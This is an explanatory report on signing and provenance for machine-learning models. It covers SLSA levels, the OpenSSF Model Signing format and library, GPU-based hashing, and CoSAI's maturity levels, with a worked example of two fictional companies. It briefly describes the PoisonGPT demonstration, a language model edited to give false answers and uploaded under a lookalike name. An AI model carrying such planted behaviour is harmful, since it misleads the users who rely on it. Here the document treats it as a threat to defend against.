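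SLSA is the closest precedent for a graded signing scheme whose top level proved hard to define, but it is weaker evidence that strict requirements stall adoption. Version 0.1 did not require projects to start at level 4, and it let low-risk projects stop at whatever level they were comfortable with. The complaint was that each level combined unrelated work. The maintainers' account also relies on feedback from early adopters and gives no figures for how many projects reached each level or gave up. Projects could reach level 3 with the right tools. SLSA's blog index lists several tools for producing level 3 provenance in 2022 and 2023, from Google, GitHub and others, but none for level 4.

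### What each build level guarantees

SLSA's build track has kept the same three levels, Build L1 to L3, since version 1.0. They are separate from CoSAI's three maturity levels for models. SLSA's *Build* sets out the current requirements.

| Level | Requirements | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Build L1 | The platform records who built the software, by what process and from which main inputs. A signature is optional. | Helps to catch mistakes, such as building from the wrong version of the code. Anyone can easily forge the record. |
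| Build L2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the record, and the consumer checks that it is authentic. | Reveals tampering after the build. Forgery takes a deliberate attack, though perhaps an easy one. |
| Build L3 | The platform also prevents builds from affecting each other and keeps its signing secrets away from the build's own steps. | Prevents tampering during the build by insiders, other customers of the platform or thieves with stolen credentials. Forgery is beyond most attackers. |

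*From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, a set of slides, describes a system that shows how L3 differs from L2. The platform's back end writes the provenance after the build job finishes, then signs it through Sigstore with its own token. The build job never has access to that token, so a malicious script inside the job could still produce a bad program but could not sign a false record of where the program came from.

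Provenance gives little protection unless somebody checks it. Version 0.1 described how producers should create provenance but not how consumers should verify it. SLSA (2023) acknowledged this gap when it published the first release candidate for version 1.0, which added guidance for consumers. They first decide which build platforms to trust, then compare each program's provenance with what they expect, such as the project's usual source repository. This comparison is needed to catch a program built from an attacker's copy of the repository, which could have valid provenance.

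A producer can deliberately publish malicious software at L3. A program's level also does not cover its *dependencies*, the outside code it uses, so a program at the highest level may contain components with no provenance.

### Source and dependency tracks in 2026

SLSA (2025) restored source-code requirements to the specification in version 1.2, released in November 2025. SLSA's *Source* defines four levels. Source L1 requires version control, and L2 adds a preserved history and provenance for each revision. At L3 the organisation must enforce its own technical rules continuously, and at L4 two trusted people must agree on every change. Two-person review, part of the original level 4, had been absent from the stable specification for more than two and a half years. The group reorganised L2 and L3 between release candidates. The values that a platform can use to report its source level still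 stop at L3.

The dependency track was still a working draft in late 2026. Ideally, consumers would apply SLSA to all their direct and indirect dependencies, but SLSA's *Dependency Track* concedes that this is not achievable across most open-source software, because most projects do not publish the necessary attestations. The draft instead asks companies to record the outside code they bring in. Dep L1 requires an inventory. L2 adds a controlled route into the company, integrity checks and a signed record. L3 blocks other routes and keeps the signing system out of reach of hostile packages, a response to the Shai-Hulud attacks on npm, in which install scripts stole credentials. The draft is still inconsistent about malware screening, because its summary says that L3 includes screening for known malware, while the detailed text leaves the choice of scans to each company.

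Hermetic builds, the other main part of the original level 4, still have no level. *Future directions* in SLSA version 1.2 suggests that a Build L4 might include them, along with complete dependency lists and reproducible builds, in which the same inputs always produce an identical file. A newer working draft of *Future directions* no longer mentions Build L4 and gives no reason. Reproducibility had long been a difficulty. Some builds cannot easily achieve it, as SLSA explains in its answers to common questions, and the maker of a closed-source program would have to show its code to outsiders or pay for several independent rebuilding systems of its own.

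### Google's proposal to treat training as a build

In October 2023 Google proposed using Sigstore and SLSA for machine-learning models. It argued that a training run resembles a build, because both turn input data into output data, and that training data resembles a dependency. It also argued that inspecting a finished model is not enough to show whether somebody has planted bad behaviour in it, so users need to know how its makers produced it.

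Google wanted producers to sign models with Sigstore after training, so that users would know they had exactly what the trainer uploaded. It expected this to discourage hubs from swapping models and to expose attacks like PoisonGPT. In that 2023 demonstration, researchers edited a language model to give false answers and uploaded it under a name close to the original maker's. With signing, an altered model would either fail verification or be traceable to its signer, but users would still have to check that the signature named the original maker.

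SLSA provenance would add a record of what went into the model. If researchers found a security flaw in a machine-learning framework, for example, users could look up which models needed retraining. Google thought SLSA required no special extensions for this, but acknowledged in the same post that describing datasets and pretrained models needed more work. Those inputs matter a great deal to a company like Calder, which starts with Fenwick's weights. Calder's provenance could list Fenwick's model as an input, but a high SLSA level for Calder's training run would not show how Fenwick had trained that model.

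The proposal was also easier to apply to small models than to large ones. Google suggested existing build platforms, such as GitHub Actions and its own Cloud Build, for training that did not need GPUs or TPUs, the specialised chips used to train large models. It released tools for signing models and experimental provenance support for smaller ones. It was still working on signing for large language models, verification when a framework loads a model, and badges that hubs could show beside signed models.

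## Signing a whole model or dataset as one unit, 2023 to 2025

The signing tools that Google released in 2023 grew into *model-signing*, an open-source library that covers a whole model with one signature. Sigstore's *Model Transparency* (2023), the library's code repository, still described the project as experimental in April 2024. A year later, OpenSSF launched the first stable version, which engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer had developed together. In June 2025, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues named the signature format OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (2025). Defining the format separately from the library lets other programs read and write the same signatures.

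### Why models need a signed list of files

Suppose Fenwick signed its two weight files and its tokenizer separately, then released a second version with new weights and a new tokenizer. Somebody could combine the new weights with the old tokenizer, by accident or on purpose, and every signature would still be valid. The model would receive the wrong numbers for some text. Red Hat objects to per-file signing for this reason. Calder also couldn't tell from separate signatures that a file was missing.

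The opposite approach is to hash the whole model as one stream of bytes and sign the result. CoSAI considers a single hash good enough for small models. It is slow for large ones because SHA-256 processes its input in order, so the work can't be split among processors. Users also have to download all the files before they can verify any of them, which is wasteful when a repository holds the same weights in several formats, such as safetensors and pickle, and Calder needs only one.

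In April 2025, according to Red Hat, Hugging Face recommended splitting model weights into files of about 20 GB and allowed no file over 50 GB. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up 2 TB, or about a hundred files of the recommended size. The main difficulty in checking a single signature on a model that large is the time it takes. Red Hat is wrong that it also requires loading the entire model into memory, since a program can hash a file a little at a time, and model-signing reads 1 MB at once by default.

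OMS avoids both sets of problems by putting one signature on a manifest.

### How OMS signs a model

Fenwick puts its three files in a folder called `fenwick-base` and runs one command:

```
model_signing sign fenwick-base --signature model.sig
```

The library first hashes each file. According to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, it defaults to computing one SHA-256 digest per file and skipping files that belong to Git, such as `.gitattributes`. It stops with an error if it finds a symbolic link (a pointer to a file stored elsewhere), unless the user allows links. It can also split large files into pieces, of 1 GB by default, and hash the pieces in parallel, which makes the manifest longer because it contains a digest for every piece.

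Next, the library lists each file's path with its digest and puts the list in canonical form, which means a fixed order and layout. From the list it computes a root digest, one value that stands for the whole model. If *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃ are the file digests in canonical order and ‖ means joining them end to end, the root is:

*R* = *H*(*d*₁ ‖ *d*₂ ‖ *d*₃)

A change to any file changes the root digest *R*. CoSAI wants a root digest so that other documents, such as SLSA provenance, can refer to the model by one value. This works only if everyone hashes the model the same way, because switching to 1 GB pieces or another hash function would give the same files a different root.

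The library then writes the root and the list into an in-toto statement and signs it. hsiangjenli, in *[tutorial] Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool*, reproduces the code that does this for an ordinary private key. It converts the statement to JSON text, adds the DSSE type and lengths, signs the result and places everything in a Sigstore bundle. Fenwick's finished signature file would look roughly like this, with invented digests:

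```
Sigstore bundle: model.sig
  verification material: certificate and transparency-log entry
  DSSE envelope
    payloadType: in-toto statement, as JSON
    payload
      subject:        fenwick-base           sha256: 7d52...
      predicateType:  model signature, version 1.0
      predicate
        serialization: whole files, SHA-256, Git files ignored
        resources:
          model-1.safetensors                sha256: 4be1...
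          model-2.safetensors                sha256: c07a...
          tokenizer.json                     sha256: 91d3...
    signatures: one
```

The subject is the whole model, and the predicate lists the individual files. The documentation is inconsistent about this. Red Hat and the README in Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) describe each file as a subject, while Sigstore's *model_signing* describes a custom predicate that identifies the model's components. The README probably describes an older layout, because the project changed its payload format shortly before version 1.0.

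The signature is *detached*, meaning it sits in its own file and leaves the model's files unchanged. CoSAI rejected putting signatures inside model files because developers would have to adapt every model format, and new formats keep appearing.

### How verification works

Calder downloads the folder and the signature, then runs:

```
model_signing verify fenwick-base \
  --signature model.sig \
  --identity release@fenwick.example \
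  --identity_provider "$PROVIDER"
```

`$PROVIDER` is the address of the login service Fenwick used. People signing by hand can choose Google, GitHub or Microsoft. The software verifies the signature and certificate and compares the signer's identity with the one in the command. It then hashes the files in Calder's folder, using the settings recorded in the signature, and compares the resulting list with the signed one.

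Suppose an intruder on the hub changes one byte of `tokenizer.json`, so its digest becomes `2f68...`. The table shows the result and what the intruder could try next.

| Change | Signature | Identity | File list |
|---|---|---|---|
| One byte of `tokenizer.json` | Valid | Matches | **Fails**: `91d3...` expected, `2f68...` found |
| The tokenizer, and its digest in `model.sig` | **Fails** | – | – |
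| The tokenizer, with a new signature from the intruder's own account | Valid | **Fails** | – |
| A weight file deleted | Valid | Matches | **Fails**: file missing |
| An extra file added | Valid | Matches | **Fails**: file not in the manifest |

In the first case the signature itself is intact, because the intruder has not touched `model.sig`. Early versions of the library did not make this clear. When Red Hat deleted a configuration file from a signed model and verified the model again, the command reported only "Signature mismatch". Since version 1.1.0, the error has included details of what differed.

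Mismatches can occur without tampering. IBM tells users of its Granite models to fetch the weights with Git's extension for large files before verifying, and to make sure they have not added, removed or modified anything. Without that extension, Git downloads small placeholder files instead of the weights, and the placeholders' digests do not match.

### Extra, ignored and missing files

If Calder kept its own notes in the model's folder, verification would fail. Version 1.1.0 added an option, `--ignore_unsigned_files`, that skips any file the manifest does not list. Calder can use this option safely only if the program that loads the model opens nothing outside the manifest. Otherwise, an intruder could add a malicious copy of the weights in pickle format, and the program might load it even though verification had passed.

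The signature also doesn't protect files that Fenwick chose to ignore when signing. Since version 1.1.0, it has listed these files, and the verifying software can skip them automatically. Sigstore's example ignores `README.md`, which has little effect on how a model runs. Ignoring a chat template would be dangerous, so Calder should read the list of ignored files before relying on a successful verification.

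CoSAI presents partial verification as a benefit of the manifest. Calder could verify the manifest's signature, hash only the safetensors files and the tokenizer, and compare those digests with the signed ones. The format allows this, but the standard command compares complete manifests and fails when a signed file is absent, as Red Hat's test showed. Calder would have to write some code, although the library's hashing function accepts a list of files to hash.

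Adding attestations to the same folder later can also invalidate the original signature. In December 2025, ralphbean (2025), a contributor to the library, proposed leaving signatures and attestations out of the manifest by default to prevent this. In a companion proposal, ralphbean suggested that these attestations identify the model by its root digest.

### Releases since version 1.0

The first stable version had a serious bug. When verification failed, the command-line program also reported that it had passed and exited with a success code, according to Sigstore's *Releases*. An automated pipeline that relied on that code would have accepted a tampered model. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug. It also reproduced the behaviour of version 0.2 "bug for bug" to restore support for that version's signatures. Version 0.2 was an experimental release, but companies had already used it in production.

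Version 1.1.0 added support for hardware signing devices, private Sigstore services and the BLAKE3 hash function. It also had a bug that broke default signing through the Python interface. Version 1.1.1, the latest release in the project's notes, fixed the bug on 10 October 2025. The signature format remains at version 1.0. Sigstore promises a stable, backwards-compatible interface, but the package's listing still labels it "alpha".

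Other groups have built on the code. One modified copy, securesign's *Model Transparency*, can sign a model stored as a container image and attach the signature in the registry. It also has a command that prints a model's digest without signing anything.

### Choosing a kind of key

The manifest is the same whichever kind of key Fenwick uses, and only the verification material in the bundle changes. OMS's designers wanted organisations to adopt the format without replacing the keys and certificates they already had.

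| Option | What Fenwick keeps | What Calder needs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyless signing | A login or workload identity | Fenwick's identity and login service | Depends on Sigstore and the login service |
| Company certificate | A private key and a certificate | A trusted root certificate | Fenwick must protect the key and renew the certificate |
| Bare key | A private key | Fenwick's public key | The key does not identify its owner |
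| Hardware token | A device that holds the private key | Fenwick's public key or a root certificate | Signing requires access to the device |

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends keyless signing for every machine-learning pipeline, and Google (2025) also favours it because it spares developers from managing keys. Sigstore's developers want training frameworks to sign a model automatically when saving it, so that nobody has to remember a separate step. The library can use the identity of an automated system, such as a GitHub Actions workflow, but this is off by default, according to Sigstore's *model_signing.signing*. The default setting requires someone to log in, which would hold up an unattended training run.

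A company may not want Sigstore's public log to show when it signs unreleased models. Since version 1.1.0, companies have been able to run a private Sigstore service instead, but they must then give consumers the details they need to trust that service.

The keyless command includes the signer's name, but the published examples for certificates specify only a root certificate. If that root also issues certificates to other companies, a signature from one of them could pass as Fenwick's. Calder can avoid this by using a root that issues certificates only to Fenwick. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* tells customers to download NVIDIA's own certificate, so another company's signature would not pass as NVIDIA's. But the certificate comes from the same online catalogue as the models. An intruder who controlled the catalogue could replace both, though a customer who had saved the certificate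 earlier would notice.

The library supports hardware tokens through PKCS #11, a standard interface to devices that store keys. A token makes Fenwick's private key harder to steal, but Calder can't tell from the signature whether Fenwick used one. Calder verifies the signature with an exported public key, as it would if the private key were stored on an ordinary disk.

### The formats CoSAI set aside

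CoSAI considered several existing standards before it recommended OMS. Some could have held the list of files, and others could have held the signature.

| Format | Usual purpose | CoSAI's objection |
|---|---|---|
| SPDX | Inventories of software components | More functions than a model signature needs |
| C2PA | Records of where media and other content came from | The same |
| OCI image format | Container images | The same |
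| PKCS #7 | Signatures with certificates | Large signatures and slower performance |
| COSE | Signatures in a compact binary format | Complex to implement and manage |
| Notary Project | Signatures on container images | Does not scale to large models and needs tools such as Docker |

CoSAI gives no measurements for these objections, and the size of a PKCS #7 signature hardly matters beside a weight file of several gigabytes. CoSAI also calls PKCS #7 and COSE more suitable than DSSE for complex workflows that need "robust security and interoperability", so it prefers DSSE mainly for its simplicity. SPDX has the advantage of being an international standard that many industries already use.

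The case against the Notary Project is stronger for companies that distribute models as ordinary folders, because they would first have to package the models as containers. CoSAI accepts that Notary fits easily into the existing systems of companies that already run Docker or Kubernetes. It says much the same of AWS Signer, Amazon's managed signing service, for customers willing to depend on Amazon.

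### How long hashing takes

Signing the manifest takes a fraction of a second, and nearly all the remaining work is hashing. An early version of Sigstore's README for the project compares two hashing methods on two machines. One method hashed the folder as a tree, and the other split files into 1 GB pieces and hashed them in parallel. The larger machine had 48 virtual processors and 200 GB of memory, and the smaller had 2 processors and 4 GB. The table gives signing times in seconds.

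| Model | Size | Large machine, tree | Large machine, parallel | Small machine, tree | Small machine, parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| roberta-base-11 | 8 KB | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| YOLOP | 215 MB | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| bertseq2seq | 2.8 GB | 4.6 | 1.9 | 18 | 13.8 |
| bert-base-uncased | 3.3 GB | 5.0 | 1.6 | 23.4 | 22.7 |
| falcon-7b | 14 GB | 12.2 | 2.1 | 124 | about 120 |

An 8 KB file takes almost no time to hash, so its row shows the fixed overhead of signing, about one second. Parallel hashing made signing the largest model nearly six times faster on the large machine but hardly helped on the small one. The small machine processed 14 GB in two minutes, and was probably limited by the speed of its disk. Verification usually took about as long as signing. The developers ran each test only once, so small differences mean little.

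The library now hashes whole files by default, so hashing a model like Fenwick's, with two large weight files, uses only two processors most of the time. Fenwick could hash the files in 1 GB pieces or switch to BLAKE3, which automatically splits a single file among processors. Sigstore's documentation suggests limiting BLAKE3 to one worker on a slow hard disk. The release notes don't include timings for BLAKE3. The developers may later hash individual tensors, the blocks of numbers that make up a model's weights.

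### Sentry and hashing on graphics processors

Even a short delay is a nuisance if Calder verifies the model each time it is loaded. Gan and Ghodsi found that GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, took up to 26 seconds to hash on an ordinary processor, depending on the hash function. The usual method also requires the weights to pass through the computer's main memory, whereas NVIDIA's GPUDirect can send them straight from storage to the graphics processor (GPU). Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, therefore hashes the weights after they reach GPU memory.

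Sentry uses a tree of hashes, as Sigstore's transparency log does. Each GPU thread hashes a block of 8,192 bytes, and thousands of threads can work at once because no block's hash depends on another's. GPT2-XL fills about a million blocks, so Sentry needs about 20 rounds of combining hashes in pairs to reach a single hash.

Machine-learning frameworks scatter a model's layers across GPU memory, and Gan and Ghodsi tried three ways of hashing them. Copying the layers into one continuous block doubled the memory required, adding 8.6 GB for GPT2-XL. Hashing the layers separately used only 54 MB extra. It was usually the slowest method, but it produces a digest for each layer, so an auditor could see which layers a fine-tuning run had changed. Hashing the layers in place, with a lookup table to direct each thread, also used 54 MB extra and was usually the fastest.

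That last method was 11 to 269 times faster than hashing on an ordinary processor, with the top figure for SHA-3. Sentry's best speedup was smaller with SHA-256, the default in model-signing, because modern processors have special instructions for it. With that function, Sentry was at most 30 times faster on the main test GPU and 52 times faster on an A100, a data-centre GPU. The baseline also hashed the data in sequence, so Sentry's lead over model-signing's parallel mode would be smaller.

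Sentry can detect tampering with the weights on Calder's disks up to the moment of loading, but the tokenizer and chat template would need a separate check. Calder couldn't compare Sentry's digest with Fenwick's existing manifest, because a tree of hashes gives a different digest from an ordinary SHA-256 hash of the file. Fenwick would have to sign Sentry's digest as well. To sign on the GPU, Sentry copies the private key into GPU memory, which is impossible if the key never leaves a hardware token. The software runs only on NVIDIA GPUs, and Gan and Ghodsi tested no model larger than GPT2-XL.

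### Signing datasets

A file list works for a fixed dataset just as it does for a model. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues include datasets among the files that one OMS signature can cover. If Calder stores its customer-service conversations in a hundred files, the library could hash and sign that folder, because the method doesn't require the files to contain weights. For a dataset published as a list of web links, the manifest would need a digest of the content behind each link, because a signature on the links alone would not reveal changes to the pages.

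File digests are harder to use when the data change or a training program does not read whole files. If Calder corrects one conversation, the digest of the entire file changes and Calder must sign a new manifest. A program that streams records from a server in random order may never have a complete file to hash.

A draft by Sharif, which is one person's proposal and not an adopted standard, would have producers sign the root of a hash tree over a training corpus. A server could then send each document with a proof like the one that Rekor, Sigstore's log, supplies for a signing event. For a corpus of a billion documents, each proof would need at most 30 hashes. The training program could check every document before using it, even if it used only a small sample, but it would have to download extra data for each document.

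Sentry takes another approach, called lattice hashing. It hashes each record separately and adds the results:

*D* = *h*(*M*₁) + *h*(*M*₂) + … + *h*(*M*ₖ) mod *q*

Here *M*₁ to *M*ₖ are the records. Sentry treats each 64-byte hash as a row of 16-bit numbers, adds the numbers in matching positions and discards any carry, so *q* is 2¹⁶. The order of the records doesn't affect the total, which suits training programs that shuffle their data. To replace a record, Calder subtracts the old record's hash, adds the new one and signs the new total. If a dataset combines material from several providers, Sentry keeps a running total for each one and checks it against that provider's signature.

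The total is complete only after the last record has been read. If somebody has tampered with the data, the training program will already have used them when the check fails, and Calder may have to discard the run. The total also can't verify a sample, because it matches only the full set. Because the hashes are added together, an attacker could search for a different set of records with the same total, though longer hashes make that search harder.

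| Situation | File list | Hash tree | Lattice hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| One record changes | Hash its whole file again | Recompute one path to the root | Subtract the old hash and add the new one |
| Records arrive in random order | Check whole files before shuffling | Check each record on arrival | Add hashes in any order and check at the end |
| Training uses only a sample | Check every file that contains part of it | Check each sampled record | The total cannot confirm it |

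Every method requires a new signature after a change.

Gan and Ghodsi tested Sentry on 50,000 small images and 40,000 short texts. With batches of 32 records, Sentry reduced checking from 41 to 13 per cent of the data-processing time for images, and from 76 to 5 per cent for texts, compared with checking on a CPU. Raising the number of providers from 1 to 128 added 15 per cent to the checking time. The whole process ran up to 27 times faster for images and 10 times faster for texts, but part of that gain came from moving other work, such as cropping and rotating images, to the GPU. Both datasets are far smaller than the text used to train a large language model.

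Software for signing datasets lags behind these designs. When version 1.0 of model-signing came out, Maruseac and colleagues listed dataset signatures as a next step. Five months later, CoSAI still expected to extend its approach to datasets "once the software components are in place". The release notes up to version 1.1.1 list no dataset features. Calder can sign a fixed folder of data with the command for models, but would need other tools for data it streams or samples.

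## The three maturity levels published in September 2025

An OMS signature shows that a model's files are the ones its signer released, but it does not cover parent models, training or test results. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* covers all of these in three maturity levels and recommends OMS as the signature format.

CoSAI belongs to OASIS Open, a consortium that publishes technical standards. The paper has five editors, two from Google, two from Thomson Reuters and one from NVIDIA. Its recommendation of the OMS format comes partly from people who built it. One editor, Mihai Maruseac, helped to develop OMS and the model-signing library, and two contributors, from NVIDIA and HiddenLayer, wrote announcements of that work with him.

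CoSAI's governing board approved the paper on 29 September 2025. According to CoSAI's *Mission and Scope*, the board has one voting member from each sponsoring company and one from the technical committee. OASIS classes the paper as a "Non-Standards Track Work Product" rather than a formal standard, and the patent provisions in OASIS's rules do not apply to it. In its announcement, *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025), OASIS Open promised companies an implementation roadmap, but the paper describes the levels only in one short table and a few general paragraphs.

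### Deciding whom to believe

CoSAI bases the scheme on the *claimant model*, in which a consumer decides whether to trust a producer before validating the signature on its claims. The model comes from work on transparency logs, where it has more roles. Trillian, a project that makes software for such logs, describes them in its *Claimant Model* documentation. A *claimant* signs a statement, and a *believer* relies on it to do something that would be unwise if it were false. A *verifier* checks whether the claim is true and reports false claims to an *arbiter*, who can act on them. For web certificates, the claimant is the certificate authority and the believer is the browser. Only a domain's owner knows whether it asked for a certificate, so the owner has to be the verifier. The browser's maker is the arbiter because it can stop accepting an authority that issues bad certificates.

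CoSAI gives the arbiter's job to the consumer, who trusts a producer less after a false claim. It does not assign the verifier's job to anyone, and mentions only that hubs could validate claims. *A guide to applying the Claimant Model*, a Google TrustFabric tutorial that CoSAI links to, shows why a verifier matters. In its example, a fictional phone maker signs its software updates and records each one in a log. A thief with the company's key could sign a malicious update and log that too. To detect it, the company's security team must compare every logged digest with its own list of releases. Somebody must then replace the stolen key, or phones will keep installing the update.

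Trillian also requires every claim to be falsifiable. Fenwick's claim that its model scores 71 on a named benchmark is falsifiable, but a claim that the model is "safe" is not unless Fenwick defines the word.

Believers can "trust but verify", acting on a claim immediately and relying on somebody to check it later, or "verify before use", waiting until it has been checked. The first suits cases where the stakes are low and the claimant has a good reputation. Calder might load Fenwick's model on a test server straight away but rerun the benchmark before letting customers use it.

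### Three kinds of claim

CoSAI gives each kind of claim a standard form that ends with "as attested by identity A". Fenwick would make an *integrity claim* by attesting that its base model has the root digest `7d52...`. Only Fenwick can say for certain whether a claim in its name is genuine, so it has to watch for forgeries.

Calder would make a *provenance claim* by attesting that it fine-tuned Fenwick's base model on its own customer-service conversations. An outsider would probably need access to Calder's training records to verify this.

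Fenwick's benchmark score would be a *generic property claim*. Software suppliers already make integrity and provenance claims. CoSAI added property claims because machine-learning systems are complex and users need help understanding how they behave. Anyone with the model and the benchmark can test the score. Any company can also add a property claim about someone else's model as a separate attestation.

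CoSAI sometimes overstates what these claims can establish. It lists authenticity, integrity and provenance among the guarantees of model signing, but a signature over the files provides only the first two. It also expects signing to help producers detect unauthorised copies, but someone who copies Fenwick's model can leave out the detached signature and sign the files under another name. An earlier log entry might help Fenwick prove that it had the files first, but if the copier changes one byte, the digests no longer match.

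CoSAI claims that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" but cites no law in support. A signature could instead help an injured customer prove that a harmful model came from Fenwick.

### What each level adds

Level 1 treats a model as an opaque set of files and ties its content to its creator's identity. Level 2 adds verifiable links between a model and the things it depends on. Level 3 adds structured information about how the producer developed the model, what properties it has and which rules it complies with. At this level, software applies policies to that information automatically. The table shows what each level would mean for someone checking Calder's fine-tuned model, assuming they know which signers to expect.

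| Level | What Calder signs | What a verifier may conclude | What stays unproved | Attacks it makes detectable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: artifact integrity | A list of the model's files and their digests | Calder vouched for exactly these files | How Calder made the model, and whether it was already harmful at signing | Somebody changes a file after signing, or releases another model in Calder's name |
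| 2: signature chaining and lineage | Also, the digests of the parent model and other inputs | Calder names these parents, and the verifier can check each parent's own signature | Whether the list is true and complete | Somebody gives Calder an altered copy of Fenwick's model before fine-tuning |
| 3: structured attestations with policy | Also, statements about training, tests and compliance | Named parties made specific claims about this model, and the claims satisfy the verifier's policy | Whether the claims are true, and how the model behaves outside the tests | Somebody skips a required test, or swaps the model after the test |

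Suppose an intruder alters the copy of Fenwick's model on Calder's disks and Calder fine-tunes it without checking. At level 1, Calder's signature on the result is valid and customers see nothing wrong. At level 2, Calder's record lists the altered parent's digest, `e8a0...`, which Fenwick never signed. A customer who follows the link to Fenwick's signature will find the mismatch. A dishonest employee could still record the digest Fenwick signed, `7d52...`, because nothing in the fine-tuned files proves which parent they came from.

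Level 3 would reveal whether the model was swapped between testing and release, because the signed test result includes the digest of the model the evaluator tested, but not whether the evaluator lied about the score.

According to CoSAI, attackers who want to hide their involvement must compromise several parties, such as the system that generates the model and the one that supports its signatures. This is true only if the two systems are separate. If Calder's training job signs with its own identity, an attacker who controls the job can produce both a bad model and a valid signed account of how Calder made it. SLSA's Build L3 addresses this weakness by keeping signing secrets away from the build, but none of CoSAI's levels requires that separation.

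### Where two assessors could disagree

CoSAI lists no requirements for its maturity levels, so two careful assessors could give the same company different levels. SLSA's first version, by contrast, listed between 2 and 20 requirements for each level.

| Case | Reason to award the level | Reason to refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1: Fenwick signs with a bare key | The signature protects the files, and Fenwick controls the key | CoSAI asks for a tie to the creator's identity, and a bare key names nobody |
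| Level 2: Fenwick trains a model from scratch and lists no datasets | The model has no parent model to link to | Datasets are dependencies too |
| Level 2: Calder records the digest of an unsigned parent | The digest identifies the parent exactly | The parent has no signature to chain to |
| Level 3: Fenwick signs a benchmark score that no customer's software checks | A structured attestation exists | No policy uses it |

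The paper is also unclear about what the levels apply to. It describes levels 1 and 2 as ways of treating models, and level 3 as a "comprehensive provenance system". Elsewhere it assigns levels to supply-chain partners, model repositories and deployment environments. If a level applies to a model, Fenwick cannot reach level 3 alone, because the consumer chooses and enforces the policy. If it applies to a company, a consumer with strict policies but no models of its own might reach level 3 without signing anything.

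CoSAI's level 3 combines what a producer publishes with what a consumer enforces. Combining them does little harm if a company uses the levels only to plan its own work, but it would cause trouble in a contract that demanded "level 3" from a supplier without listing the required attestations. SLSA's maintainers faced a similar problem when their early levels combined unrelated requirements, and responded by dividing the specification into tracks.

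### Whether level 2 has to come before level 3

CoSAI calls the levels "progressive stages", and OASIS Open presents lineage as the step between basic signatures and attestations with policy. In a blog post about the paper, CoSAI (2025) asks companies which level best balances their security needs with complexity. This implies that a company may stop below level 3, but it doesn't imply that the company may skip level 2.

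Technically, many level 3 claims do not need level 2. A signed benchmark score has to identify the model by its digest but doesn't have to list the model's parents. Calder's software could enforce a rule requiring a score of at least 65, signed by an evaluator Calder trusts, even if Fenwick had published no lineage.

Other policies do depend on lineage. CoSAI gives the example of a company that rejects models trained on untrusted data. A customer applying that rule to Calder's model would need links back to Fenwick's training data as well as to Calder's conversations. Auditors who find that a model is biased would also need links back to all its training data to trace the problem to a dataset.

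Organizations can also apply policies before level 3. CoSAI tells every consumer to compare the signer's identity with a deployment policy, which requires only a level 1 signature, and a ban on pickle files can be enforced without any signature.

The work on OMS gives another reason to doubt the fixed order. In *Signing the Future*, an OpenSSF podcast interview from July 2026, Maruseac described two attestations producers might want to add to a model's signature. One records an evaluation score, which belongs to level 3, and the other records that model B is a quantized version of model A, which belongs to level 2. The same limit affects both, because an OMS signature file holds only one predicate. Producers can put other attestations in separate files, but Maruseac warned that a model with a long history could end up with a few weight files and tens of files of signatures and attestations.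 Version 2 of the format should hold them together.

A company can therefore choose its next step based on what it needs to know. If it needs to find every model affected by a bad dataset, it should record lineage first. If it only needs proof that a model passed a test, it can begin with a signed test result.

### When a supplier is at a lower level

Few companies can choose the maturity level of every supplier. CoSAI expects that consumers with full provenance systems will receive models with only basic signatures. It says these systems must "gracefully degrade" their checks while keeping appropriate guarantees. It also says companies need fallbacks that preserve partial verification, but it does not describe one.

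Suppose Calder's policy requires Fenwick's signature, a list of training datasets and a signed benchmark score, but Fenwick provides only the signature. Calder can still confirm that the files are the ones Fenwick signed. It can run the benchmark itself and sign the result in its own name. Calder cannot reconstruct the list of datasets, because the weights don't contain a reliable record of them. It must ask Fenwick for the list, accept the model without it or reject the model.

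If Calder accepts the gap, it should record the exception. CoSAI allows a consumer that becomes a producer to pass on the information it has validated. Calder's lineage record could state that the base model came from Fenwick and that its training data are unknown. Calder's customers could verify the chain back to Fenwick's release but no further, and could decide whether that was enough.

If Calder's software accepts a basic signature whenever other attestations are missing, an intruder on the hub can delete the attestations to get a weaker check. The intruder still cannot change the model, but could hide that Fenwick had trained it on a dataset that Calder's policy forbids. Calder can prevent this by deciding in advance which attestations it expects from each supplier and stopping the deployment if one is missing.

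Long chains also raise the question of how many generations of parents a consumer should check. OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026) reports that a group working on end-to-end model provenance is studying this. One possibility is a signed summary from a party that has already checked the earlier stages. This would save work, but the consumer would have to trust the signer.

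### C2PA's levels of depth

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for signed records that show where images and other media came from. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* applies these records to models and describes provenance "in levels of depth". These levels start with the model, continue to the training data, and end with the training process and the environment in which it ran. The record should go deeper as the consumer's risk increases.

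The most basic C2PA record names the type of model and lets a consumer verify the signature and the files, much like CoSAI's level 1. In a more detailed record, the producer also lists each training dataset as an *ingredient*, with its address and digest. A fine-tuned model has two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning dataset. C2PA therefore needs no separate level for lineage. It also treats parent models and datasets the same way, a question CoSAI leaves open.

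C2PA is also more specific about data: it suggests separate lists for the training, test and evaluation sets, so that consumers can assess whether the producer picked them selectively. A generated image can also list the model as an ingredient, so that anyone who receives the image can look up the model's record.

The deepest level is the least complete, as it was in SLSA's first version. C2PA suggests that a record could include the tools that prepared the data, the training settings and the security of the training environment, but places this under "future guidance". C2PA has no pass criteria either. Its levels have one advantage over CoSAI's: they describe only how much information a producer supplies, so a model's depth does not depend on whether a consumer enforces a policy.

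### CoSAI's follow-up

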